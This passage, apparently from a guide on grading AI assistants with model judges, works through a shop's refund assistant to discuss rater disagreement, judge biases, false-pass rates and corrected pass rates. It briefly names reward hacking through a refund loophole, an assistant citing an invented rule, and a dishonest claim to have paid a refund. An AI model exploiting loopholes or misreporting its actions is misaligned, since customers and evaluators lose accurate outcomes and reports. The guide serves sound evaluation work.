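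Anthropic adds that in other contexts, a clever way around a restriction could count as *reward hacking*, exploiting the rules of a task in a way its designers didn't intend. Suppose the shop refuses refunds after thirty days but allows exchanges at any time, and each exchange starts a new thirty-day refund period. An assistant could exchange a three-month-old kettle and then refund the replacement. Neither code nor a model can determine from the policy whether the shop would approve of this, so the person responsible for the policy has to decide.

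Tests that prescribe every step are especially likely to reject good solutions, and Anthropic generally recommends grading the result instead. The shop shouldn't test whether the assistant reads the policy before or after looking up the order. But it should check that the assistant verifies the customer's identity before payment, because verifying it afterwards doesn't protect anyone.

### The limits of human judges

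Human judges can notice that a rule makes no sense or that a customer would feel insulted, but they need to know the subject they are grading. In RAND's study, research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded answers about specialised laboratory techniques, and their scores differed from the experts' by an average of 19% of the scale.

People also get tired, which Anthropic lists among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. If one employee graded all 200 of the shop's attempts, the last verdicts might be less careful than the first. The shop can divide the work into short sessions, shuffle the order and include a few attempts twice to see whether the verdicts change. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) points out that people who supervise AI judgements tend to defer to them, so it helps to hide the model's verdict from anyone reviewing a disputed case until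 they have decided.

Even alert experts disagree, and how much they disagree depends on what they are asked to judge. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant, similar to the shop's, that answers students' questions about policy. Three people scored its answers from 0 to 2. Their average kappa was 0.87 on whether the answers were grounded in the source documents and 0.60 on whether they were correct. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts checked answers to 101 professional tasks against detailed criteria, and their kappa was 0.589. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 between experts who rated conversations about conflict resolution and project management, even after several rounds of training on the rubric.

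The disagreement was far worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight factors, using the same rubric and instructions. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. This measure is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from the responses and close to 0 when most of it comes from other sources, such as differences between raters. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their disagreements were systematic and reflected different views of good care, so averaging their scores would not have settled which view was right.

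Experts can agree much more in the same field when the questions are narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians. Its developers had narrowed the questions and arranged them so that each answer determines what the rater considers next. But even there, clinicians disagreed 34% of the time on how well a chatbot guided users to human care, according to the validation study *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). The two projects used different tasks and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a better rubric helps more when experts read the wording differently than when they want different things.

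Disagreement among experts also limits what a model judge can achieve. In *PRBench*, two of the three model judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, roughly the same as the experts had with each other, so either model could stand in for an expert about as well as a second expert could. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if experts can't apply a rubric consistently, a model that copies one of them may only be learning that person's habits.

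### Four ways to use a model judge

In *single-answer scoring*, the model grades one attempt at a time against the rubric. This suits a release gate because each attempt gets its own verdict, but the result depends on how strict the model is. Hughes and Alexander had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 grade the same 40 student projects. The two models' scores correlated at 0.85, but Sonnet's averaged 25.4 points out of 45 and GPT-5.2's averaged 20.3.

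In *pairwise comparison*, the model reads two attempts at the same case and chooses the better one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, note that comparisons are generally more stable than scores. The method would help the shop choose between its assistant and the rival product. But it can't produce a pass rate, because the better of two attempts may still be unacceptable. If both attempts pay $60 without checking who is writing, the judge may choose the more polite one.

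The shop can also give the model a *reference answer*, such as an explanation an expert wrote for the kettle case. Like a criterion written for a single case, this means the model doesn't have to work out the policy itself. But the model may treat the reference as the only acceptable answer, as the airline test did. The instructions should therefore distinguish the facts every explanation must contain from wording that can vary.

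A *panel* combines verdicts from several models, often by majority vote. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when all three make the same errors. A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single model judge slightly outperformed a panel on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis.

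### Checking rubric items in long transcripts

The shop's model judge has to find evidence in a transcript that may contain many messages and tool calls. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for this task. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an AI system's output with one yes-or-no criterion. Of these, 1,615 use research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 use records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.808). The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

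They tested 18 models and scored them by balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models came close to the human reference in both domains. A typical team may get worse results, however, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

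The models erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one simplified example, the criterion is that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to show a secret key but mentions the hidden rule that forbids showing it. The judge passes the attempt because the refusal was right, although mentioning the rule broke the criterion.

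Strictness also varied with the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on research reports. A model's strictness in one field is therefore weak evidence of how strictly it will judge refunds.

Peng and colleagues tested ways of improving the judges, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. Telling the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The shop should therefore test changes to its judging instructions on the model it will use.

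Asking about several criteria in one call, or *batching*, saves money because the model reads the transcript only once. On research reports, batching changed accuracy only slightly, and not always for the worse. On coding records, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. If its transcripts are long, the shop should ask about the explanation and the politeness in separate calls.

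They also had each model judge the same item several times and took the majority verdict. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, because repetition removes random variation but not errors the model makes every time. Votes from different models may correct more of those errors. The three leading models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. This is still probably more than chance would produce. If overlap means the number of errors both models make divided by the number either makes, two independent judges that are each wrong on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%.

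### Simple and elaborate grading methods

Developers have tried to improve model judges with methods more complicated than a plain rubric. For RAND, Dev and colleagues compared five methods against expert scores. The *single-rubric* method puts the whole rubric and the answer into one call. In *metaprompting*, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The *list-of-items* method asks about one item per call and adds up the results. In *criteria decomposition*, a model splits a general rubric into weighted parts. The fifth method uses *DSPy*, a program that searches for better instructions. Criteria decomposition and the DSPy method were tuned on artificial examples.

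The table gives the average gap between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scoring scale. PERSUADE has student essays, HarmBench has replies to harmful requests, BioTAQ has biology answers, and TwistDNA has records of agents trying to order DNA.

| Test | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4 | 13.1 | – | 13.6 | 20.2 |
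| HarmBench | 9.8 | 43.6 | – | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | – | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | – | 18.8 |

The single rubric did best on three of the four tests and nearly matched metaprompting on the essays. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, especially on BioTAQ, which has only 48 answers. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted its instructions too closely to the artificial examples, and that metaprompting sometimes adds noise. They tested only five models, four of them from OpenAI and all from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

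RAND also compared GPT-4.1, using a single rubric, with non-expert human graders. The model's average error was 3 percentage points lower than the humans' on the essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, which was not. RAND estimates that the model used less than a thousandth of the time and money. But only three people graded each test, and error was measured against expert scores, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can replace experts.

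These results are compatible with the advice to use separate criteria and separate calls. In RAND's decomposition method, a model divided a general rubric and software chose the weights, whereas the shop's experts write specific criteria themselves. The list-of-items method is closer to what the shop does, and it helped some weaker models. On BioTAQ, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly. The shop can therefore start with its experts' wording and one call per criterion, and make the method more complex only if doing so brings the judge's verdicts closer to the experts'.

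### Position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. In an extreme case reported by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B compared answers from two other models and chose the designated model's answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, and a perfectly consistent judge about 50%, so the order seems to have determined nearly all its choices.

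*Length bias* is the tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. It affects single-answer scoring as well as comparisons. Hughes and Alexander told their judge not to let jargon or wordiness influence it. The shop can test for this by adding a few empty sentences to some of the assistant's explanations and checking whether the scores rise.

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Tech Times suggests this may happen because models tend to rate predictable text more highly, and a model's own writing is especially predictable to it. The bias is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answer on merit.

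Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing answers of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. If two answers' average scores were within 0.25 points of each other, the researchers treated them as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. To allow for general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, the researchers also had it compare pairs of other models' answers. They defined the bias as

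self-preference = share of pairs in which the model chooses its own answer in both orders − share in which it chooses a designated answer by another model in both orders

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answers in 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the other direction. It chose its own answers in 19.3% of pairs and the designated answers in 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points.

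A capable judge can be biased towards its own answers or against them. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, a more mixed result than Tech Times's report that greater capability often came with more self-preference. In their tests, 13 models recognised the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Six of these models favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured others' answers by more than 8, and three fell in between.

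The method depends on the two scoring models correctly identifying equally good answers. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.658, although human experts agreed with 79.8% of the resulting classifications on a deliberately difficult sample. The study also doesn't fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for related models. An earlier study, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), found that writing style and the data used in later stages of training both affect self-preference, so related models may well share it.

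Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference bias by having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority choice. Across four strongly biased models, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average.

Choosing a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it doesn't rule it out, because one model may have learned from text that the other produced. Hughes and Alexander's main judge and their top-scoring model both came from Anthropic. They checked the judge against human grades and GPT-5.2 on the student projects, but agreement on students' work can't show whether a judge favours its own developer's models. The shop should compare its judge's grades with people's grades on the assistant's attempts and,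 if it is choosing between products, on the rival's attempts too.

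## Checking a judge and correcting for its errors

To compare the judge's grades with people's, the shop needs a *hand-labelled sample*, a set of attempts that trusted people have scored. Many evaluators skip this step. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a model judge explicitly checked it against human judgement.

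To check a judge fully, a team first labels a sample and counts the judge's false passes and false fails separately. The team then revises the judge, tests it on labelled examples not used in the revision, and repeats the test on a schedule.

### Counting false passes and false fails

Two people who know the refund policy score 150 attempts separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements. They find 100 good results and 50 bad ones. The judge then scores the same attempts:

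| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good results** | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| **Bad results** | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The judge's *true-pass rate*, the share of good results it passes, is 98%. Its *false-pass rate*, the share of bad results it passes, is 40%. It agrees with the people on 128 of the 150 attempts, or 85%. If 95% of the sample had been good, the same judge would have agreed with the people 96% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60) while still passing 40% of the bad results.

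Judges often make this kind of error. AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models judge feedback written by other models. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 34 to 41 points.

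Google similarly warned in its October 2026 guidance on auditing model judges that a lenient judge can look accurate when most test items are valid (reported by Lagonsin, 2026, in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). It recommends using chance-corrected measures of agreement with experts, scoring the same output repeatedly to check the judge's consistency, and comparing at least two models.

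Finding 50 bad results takes some effort. If about 83% of the assistant's attempts are good, a random sample of 150 will contain only about 26 bad ones. The shop can add attempts from older versions of the assistant or introduce faults into good transcripts, but the mistakes in both have to resemble those the current assistant makes. It also shouldn't look for bad results mainly among the attempts the judge failed, because the judge would then seem better at catching them than it is.

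### Revising the judge and testing it on new labels

The shop should keep these 150 attempts for the final test and revise the judge on a different labelled set, taken from its tuning cases. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* describes the same division, in which developers refine the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently match people's and then test it on new inputs.

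Reading the verdicts the judge got wrong usually suggests what to change. For example, the judge might pass refusals that cite a rule the shop doesn't have, because its instructions don't include looking the rule up in the policy. Adding that step could reduce false passes, but it could also make the judge fail explanations that paraphrase a real rule. The shop therefore has to count false passes and false fails again after each revision.

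New labels matter because choosing the best of many revisions also selects for luck. If the shop tried ten versions of the instructions that all had a real false-pass rate of 40%, and their errors were independent, the luckiest version would pass only about 15 of 50 bad results. The shop would then report a false-pass rate of 30% for a judge that was no better than before. Versions of the same instructions tend to make the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the shop can measure it only with labels it didn't use during revision.

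The shop should also test the judge in the same setup it will use for grading. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges become more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. In one example, an AI system told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked a large set of rules that included that one. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Clearer rules and further training reduced it, but asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help. If the shop measures the error rate one criterion at a time, it may therefore underestimate the errors of a judge that applies the whole rubric at once.

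### How design choices change a judge's strictness

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on its setup. They tested ten models as judges on two rating tasks and one classification task. In the rating tasks, the judges scored the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. They ran each model with every combination of three levels of instruction detail and four rating scales, which made 120 designs per task. They converted all scores to a 1-to-7 scale and compared them with the average ratings of 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

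On average, a design's mean score differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could move the mean by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did. The researchers suspect that judges read the zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the range. Among the other scales, switching from one to another moved toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average.

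For the classification task, the judges saw the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and decided whether an AI system's answer to each was right. The 60 judge designs combined ten models, three levels of detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst reached 92.7%. Lower reasoning effort made no meaningful difference.

The kind of error varied with the judge's instructions and model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. This is different from the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and from a general tendency to score high. Leniency averaged 81.3% with the shortest instructions and 52.4% with the longest, and switching models could change it by up to 56.1 percentage points. A judge with 96.5% accuracy and 81.3% leniency would make about 21 errors on 600 answers, and about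 17 of them would be false passes.

Such changes can still affect a release decision. If two judges each make 21 errors but their leniency differs by 56.1 points, the more lenient one makes about 12 more false passes and 12 fewer false fails. It therefore passes about 24 more answers, which raises the pass rate by 4 points even though the judges are equally accurate. That difference is larger than the 3 points by which the shop's assistant cleared its threshold.

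The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the answer key came partly from the judges' own verdicts. When at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an answer, the researchers accepted the majority verdict as correct, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would be counted as correct. The researchers settled the other 47 answers by hand. On those, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

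### Severity and halo

In essay grading, a judge's severity can matter a lot even when its rankings look normal. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays, scoring each essay at least three times. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already graded.

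On the Portuguese essays, all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56, but they differed widely in severity. Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained people differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while those of the models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people on a measure of spread that allows for this.

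A judge's severity matters most when there is a pass mark. Sunkavalli set one at 600 points and tested Amazon's Nova Lite, which scored essays 148 points too low on average. Of all the essays, 56% were false fails, meaning they passed under the human scores but failed under Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then *calibrated* the judge by measuring its average gap from the human scores on 100 essays and adjusting its scores on the other essays by that amount. False fails fell to 10% of all essays, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26%. Adjusting every score by the same amount can correct a judge that is too severe overall, but not one that misjudges which essays are better.

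A small sample was enough to find most of the offset. Across the judges, calibrating on 10 essays reduced the typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human scores) from 191 points to 167, and calibrating on 100 reduced it to 160. But the offset may differ between good and bad work. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were relatively harder on the better essays. On a third there was no such pattern, and on the fourth they were relatively harder on the weaker essays.

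Sunkavalli also tested whether judges show a *halo effect*, in which a general impression of an essay influences its separate scores for qualities such as grammar and argument. When models and trained people graded the same English essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people. An earlier comparison had suggested that models might be more prone to it, but the models had graded Portuguese essays and the people English ones. Sunkavalli regards the question of whether models are more prone to it as open. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect, which is another reason for the shop to ask about the explanation and the politeness separately.

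Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli also registered the hypothesis that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. This hypothesis failed too. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but every reversal was small enough that it could be due to chance. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones may still be real. For the shop, severity has been shown to be a problem for pass marks, but not for choosing between judges.

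These numbers come only from essay grading, and the reference scores are imperfect. The Portuguese scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their graders. The models also had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. On the English essays, rewording the rubric changed how the judges ranked by severity. The shop therefore has to measure its own judge's severity on refund cases instead of relying on someone else's results.

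### Why repeated scoring adds stability but not accuracy

A judge's score for an attempt combines the attempt's quality, the judge's severity, the judge's particular view of that attempt, and random variation between runs. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces only the random variation, so if a judge scores 148 points too low, the average of a hundred of its scores will still be about 148 points too low.

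In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, variation between runs made up 7.8% of the total variance, differences in judges' severity 16.7%, and judges' disagreements about particular essays 14.3%. Nine of the 12 judges met a common standard for reliability with a single score per essay. But on three of the four sets of English essays, the best judge's error was at least as large as the gap between two trained people, even with three scores per essay.

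Splitting up the variance like this is called a *generalizability study*. Researchers can use the results to predict how reliable other combinations of prompts, models and runs would be. With q prompts, m models and r runs of each combination, the variance of the error in ranking results is

error variance = V(prompt) / q + V(model) / m + V(prompt and model) / qm + V(run) / qmr

The first three terms measure how much different prompts, models and prompt-model combinations disagree about which results are better. More runs shrink only the last term. An evaluator who uses a pass mark must also add the variance that arises because some prompts and some models grade more harshly than others.

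Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated ratings of language learners' polite requests. Both coefficients in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per result | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
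| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |

Four calls spread over two prompts and two models do better than five calls with one prompt and one model. Kishore chose the variances, so the table only illustrates the method, and real judges could give a different pattern. Kishore also gave all the simulated models the same bias toward long answers. None of the reliability or agreement measures revealed it. It appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the models' scores and people's scores grew with answer length. The shop could run the same check on its 150 labelled attempts.

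Repeated votes from real judges have the same limits. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on choosing the better of two answers in a deliberately misleading benchmark. The model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. The votes' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94, so additional votes mostly repeated the first. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) suggests giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that similar models don't count as independent opinions.

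### Whether a judge notices changes that matter

A judge may be consistent because it overlooks changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by editing claims that judges had to check against evidence, such as statements about scientific results. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim go further than the evidence, so the verdict should have changed. For example, a study might show that a method works in one river basin, while the edited claim says it works in all of them. Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go too far.

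The researchers asked seven judges for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1% of the relevant edits. The judges changed their verdicts on 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim, but only 26.2% of those that made it sound more certain. The rate was lowest, at 21.0%, for edits that removed a cautious word such as "may".

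Consistency checks alone would miss this. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and most of the edits were subtle, so stronger judges might do better on refund cases. To find out, the shop can add subtler pairs to the ones it wrote to test its rubric. In one pair, "we can refund damage reported within thirty days" might become "we can refund damage whenever you report it", which should change the verdict. Another pair might differ only in tone, and the verdict should stay the same.

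Chen and colleagues also found that public sets of labelled answers can be poor tests of a judge. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers the labels preferred, using features such as length and punctuation. On four widely used sets, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In RewardBench, one of these sets, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with such labels partly because it favours features like length, rather than because it recognises better answers. The shop's own sample could have the same flaw if, say, its bad results came from an old version of the assistant that wrote much shorter messages.

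### How much agreement is enough

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes minimum levels for Krippendorff's alpha that depend on what is at stake:

| Use of the scores | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on release, compliance or regulatory reports | 0.80 |

Many evaluators report no figure that can be compared with these levels. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share across the whole field may differ.

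Caban objects to borrowing cutoffs from other fields. The most popular scale, by Landis and Koch, labels a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", but it comes from behavioural research with human raters and has no special authority for AI judges. The objection partly applies to Caban's own levels. The 0.67 level comes from Krippendorff's advice on content analysis, and the two higher levels are proposals that no study has tested against the results of real release decisions.

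Fixed cutoffs are also hard to apply because kappa depends on the pass rate. The shop's judge has a kappa of about 0.66 when 83% of the results are good, but only 0.33 when 99% are.

A cutoff for a judge's agreement with people can also be set higher than people's agreement with each other. On one set of comparisons, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.753 between the best judge and people, and 0.920 among people. On another task, the figures were 0.620 and 0.562. A minimum of 0.70 would accept the first judge, although it falls well short of human agreement, and reject the second, although it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. When people disagree as much as they did on the second task, the evaluation may need a clearer rubric more than a better judge.

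The shop can instead work out how accurate the judge must be for its decision. The judge passes 98% of good results, so an observed pass rate of 88% shows that at least 85% of the results are good only if the judge passes no more than about 31% of bad ones. The shop's judge passes 40% of bad results, so the 88% doesn't show that at least 85% are good.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate what the pass rate would have been without the errors. The judge's passes consist of the good results it recognises and the bad results it lets through:

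observed pass rate = share good × true-pass rate + share bad × false-pass rate

The two shares add up to 1, so the shop can solve for the share of good results:

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For the refund assistant, this is (0.88 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.48 / 0.58, or about 83%, so about 165 of the 200 attempts were good and 35 were bad. The judge passed about 162 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones, which together make up the 176 passes. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

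The shop estimates the false-pass rate from only 50 bad results, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.53. At 0.27, the corrected pass rate is 86%, and at 0.53 it is 78%. The shop therefore can't tell whether the assistant really reaches 85%.

This range still leaves out the uncertainty in the other two rates. If the 200 cases and the labelled attempts are independent, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

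√(S² + g² × T² + (1 − g)² × F²) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

where g is the corrected pass rate, and S, T and F are the standard errors of the observed pass rate, the true-pass rate and the false-pass rate. For the shop, this gives a margin of 9.6 points, about twice the 4.5 points before the correction, and the shop's groups of similar cases would widen it further. Labelling four times as many bad results would reduce the margin only to 8.9 points. A judge with a false-pass rate of 10% would reduce it to 6.7, because dividing by a larger number magnifies the other errors less. Improving the judge is therefore more useful here than measuring its faults more precisely.

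The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The people's labels are correct. If they overlook the same invented rule as the judge, the formula treats a bad result as good.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the labelled sample. If the sample's bad results are easier to spot than those in the test, the corrected pass rate will be too high.
- The judge passes good results more often than bad ones. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.
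- The model, instructions and rubric are the same in both places.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A judge might easily spot a wrongly refused refund but miss the assistant's dishonest claim to have paid one. Its false-pass rate would then change with the mix of requests, so the shop should estimate that rate separately for each type of request. Comparisons with the rival product may also need a different correction for each model, since a judge may favour one model's style. Chen and colleagues add that any flaws in the labels carry over into the correction. For example, if the bad results in the sample are recognisable by their length, the measured error rates will not apply outside the sample.

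The shop can avoid the second assumption by labelling attempts from the test itself. Suppose people check all 24 attempts that the judge failed and a random 60 of the 176 it passed. If 3 of the 24 and 55 of the 60 are good, the estimated pass rate is

0.12 × 3/24 + 0.88 × 55/60 = 82%.

This doesn't require the judge to make errors at the same rates elsewhere, but the shop needs new labels for every test. The shop can reuse error rates from a separate sample as long as the assumptions hold.

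Corrections can work well when the labelled data resemble the new data. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a regression method that estimates how often each judge recognises valid and invalid outputs. With five human-labelled datasets for calibration, the method's largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best group of 14 judges without the correction. All of these estimates are of totals, so the shop can calculate that about 14 of the assistant's passes are bad but can't tell which ones.

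### Rechecking when the judge changes

Error rates also go out of date. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all of them:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

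A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average score fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift between versions while agreement with people stayed the same. That prediction also failed, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Tracking agreement can therefore reveal a new version, but not whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

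Updating a judge doesn't always change how well it chooses between answers. Yang and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between successive versions of MiniMax's M2 models. But most of their tests had the judge pick the better of two answers, and an update can leave those choices unchanged while making the judge much stricter about which answers pass.

The shop should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, and have the judge rescore the same labelled attempts every month and whenever the model, instructions or rubric changes. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100. A pass or fail carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so the shop should rescore all 150 of its attempts. If a new version changes six verdicts, all from fail to pass, the shift is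 unlikely to be due to chance. The shop should then measure both error rates again before comparing new pass rates with old ones.

A provider may also withdraw the old version, as happened with Sonnet 4 midway through Sunkavalli's study, so the shop should save the assistant's transcripts and final database states along with the verdicts. A new judge can then score the old attempts. If the shop changes its refund policy or the assistant starts making new kinds of mistakes, people will also have to label new attempts, even if the judge has stayed the same.

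## Deciding when a single case counts as passed

Once a judge has scored each criterion, evaluators need a rule for combining the scores into a single verdict on the case. The pass rate would depend on this rule even if the judge were perfectly accurate.

### Rules for combining criteria

The shop could require a case to meet every criterion, or it could use a weighted rule, which requires only a minimum total score. It could also use a mixed rule, which requires both a minimum total and a minimum score on each criterion.

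Suppose the judge scores each criterion in the kettle case from 1 to 5. In one attempt, the assistant does everything right except that its explanation cites a rule the shop doesn't have:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $60 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Checks identity before paying | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Gives an explanation that matches the policy | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Sends a confirmation | 2 | 5 | 10 |
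| Is polite | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | | **113 of 125, or 90.4%** |

If the explanation had been vague instead of false, it might have scored 3, for a total of 93.6%. The rules treat the two explanations differently:

| Rule | Invented rule | Vague explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion scores at least 4 | Fail | Fail |
| Total of at least 85% | Pass | Pass |
| Total of at least 85%, and no criterion below 3 | Fail | Pass |

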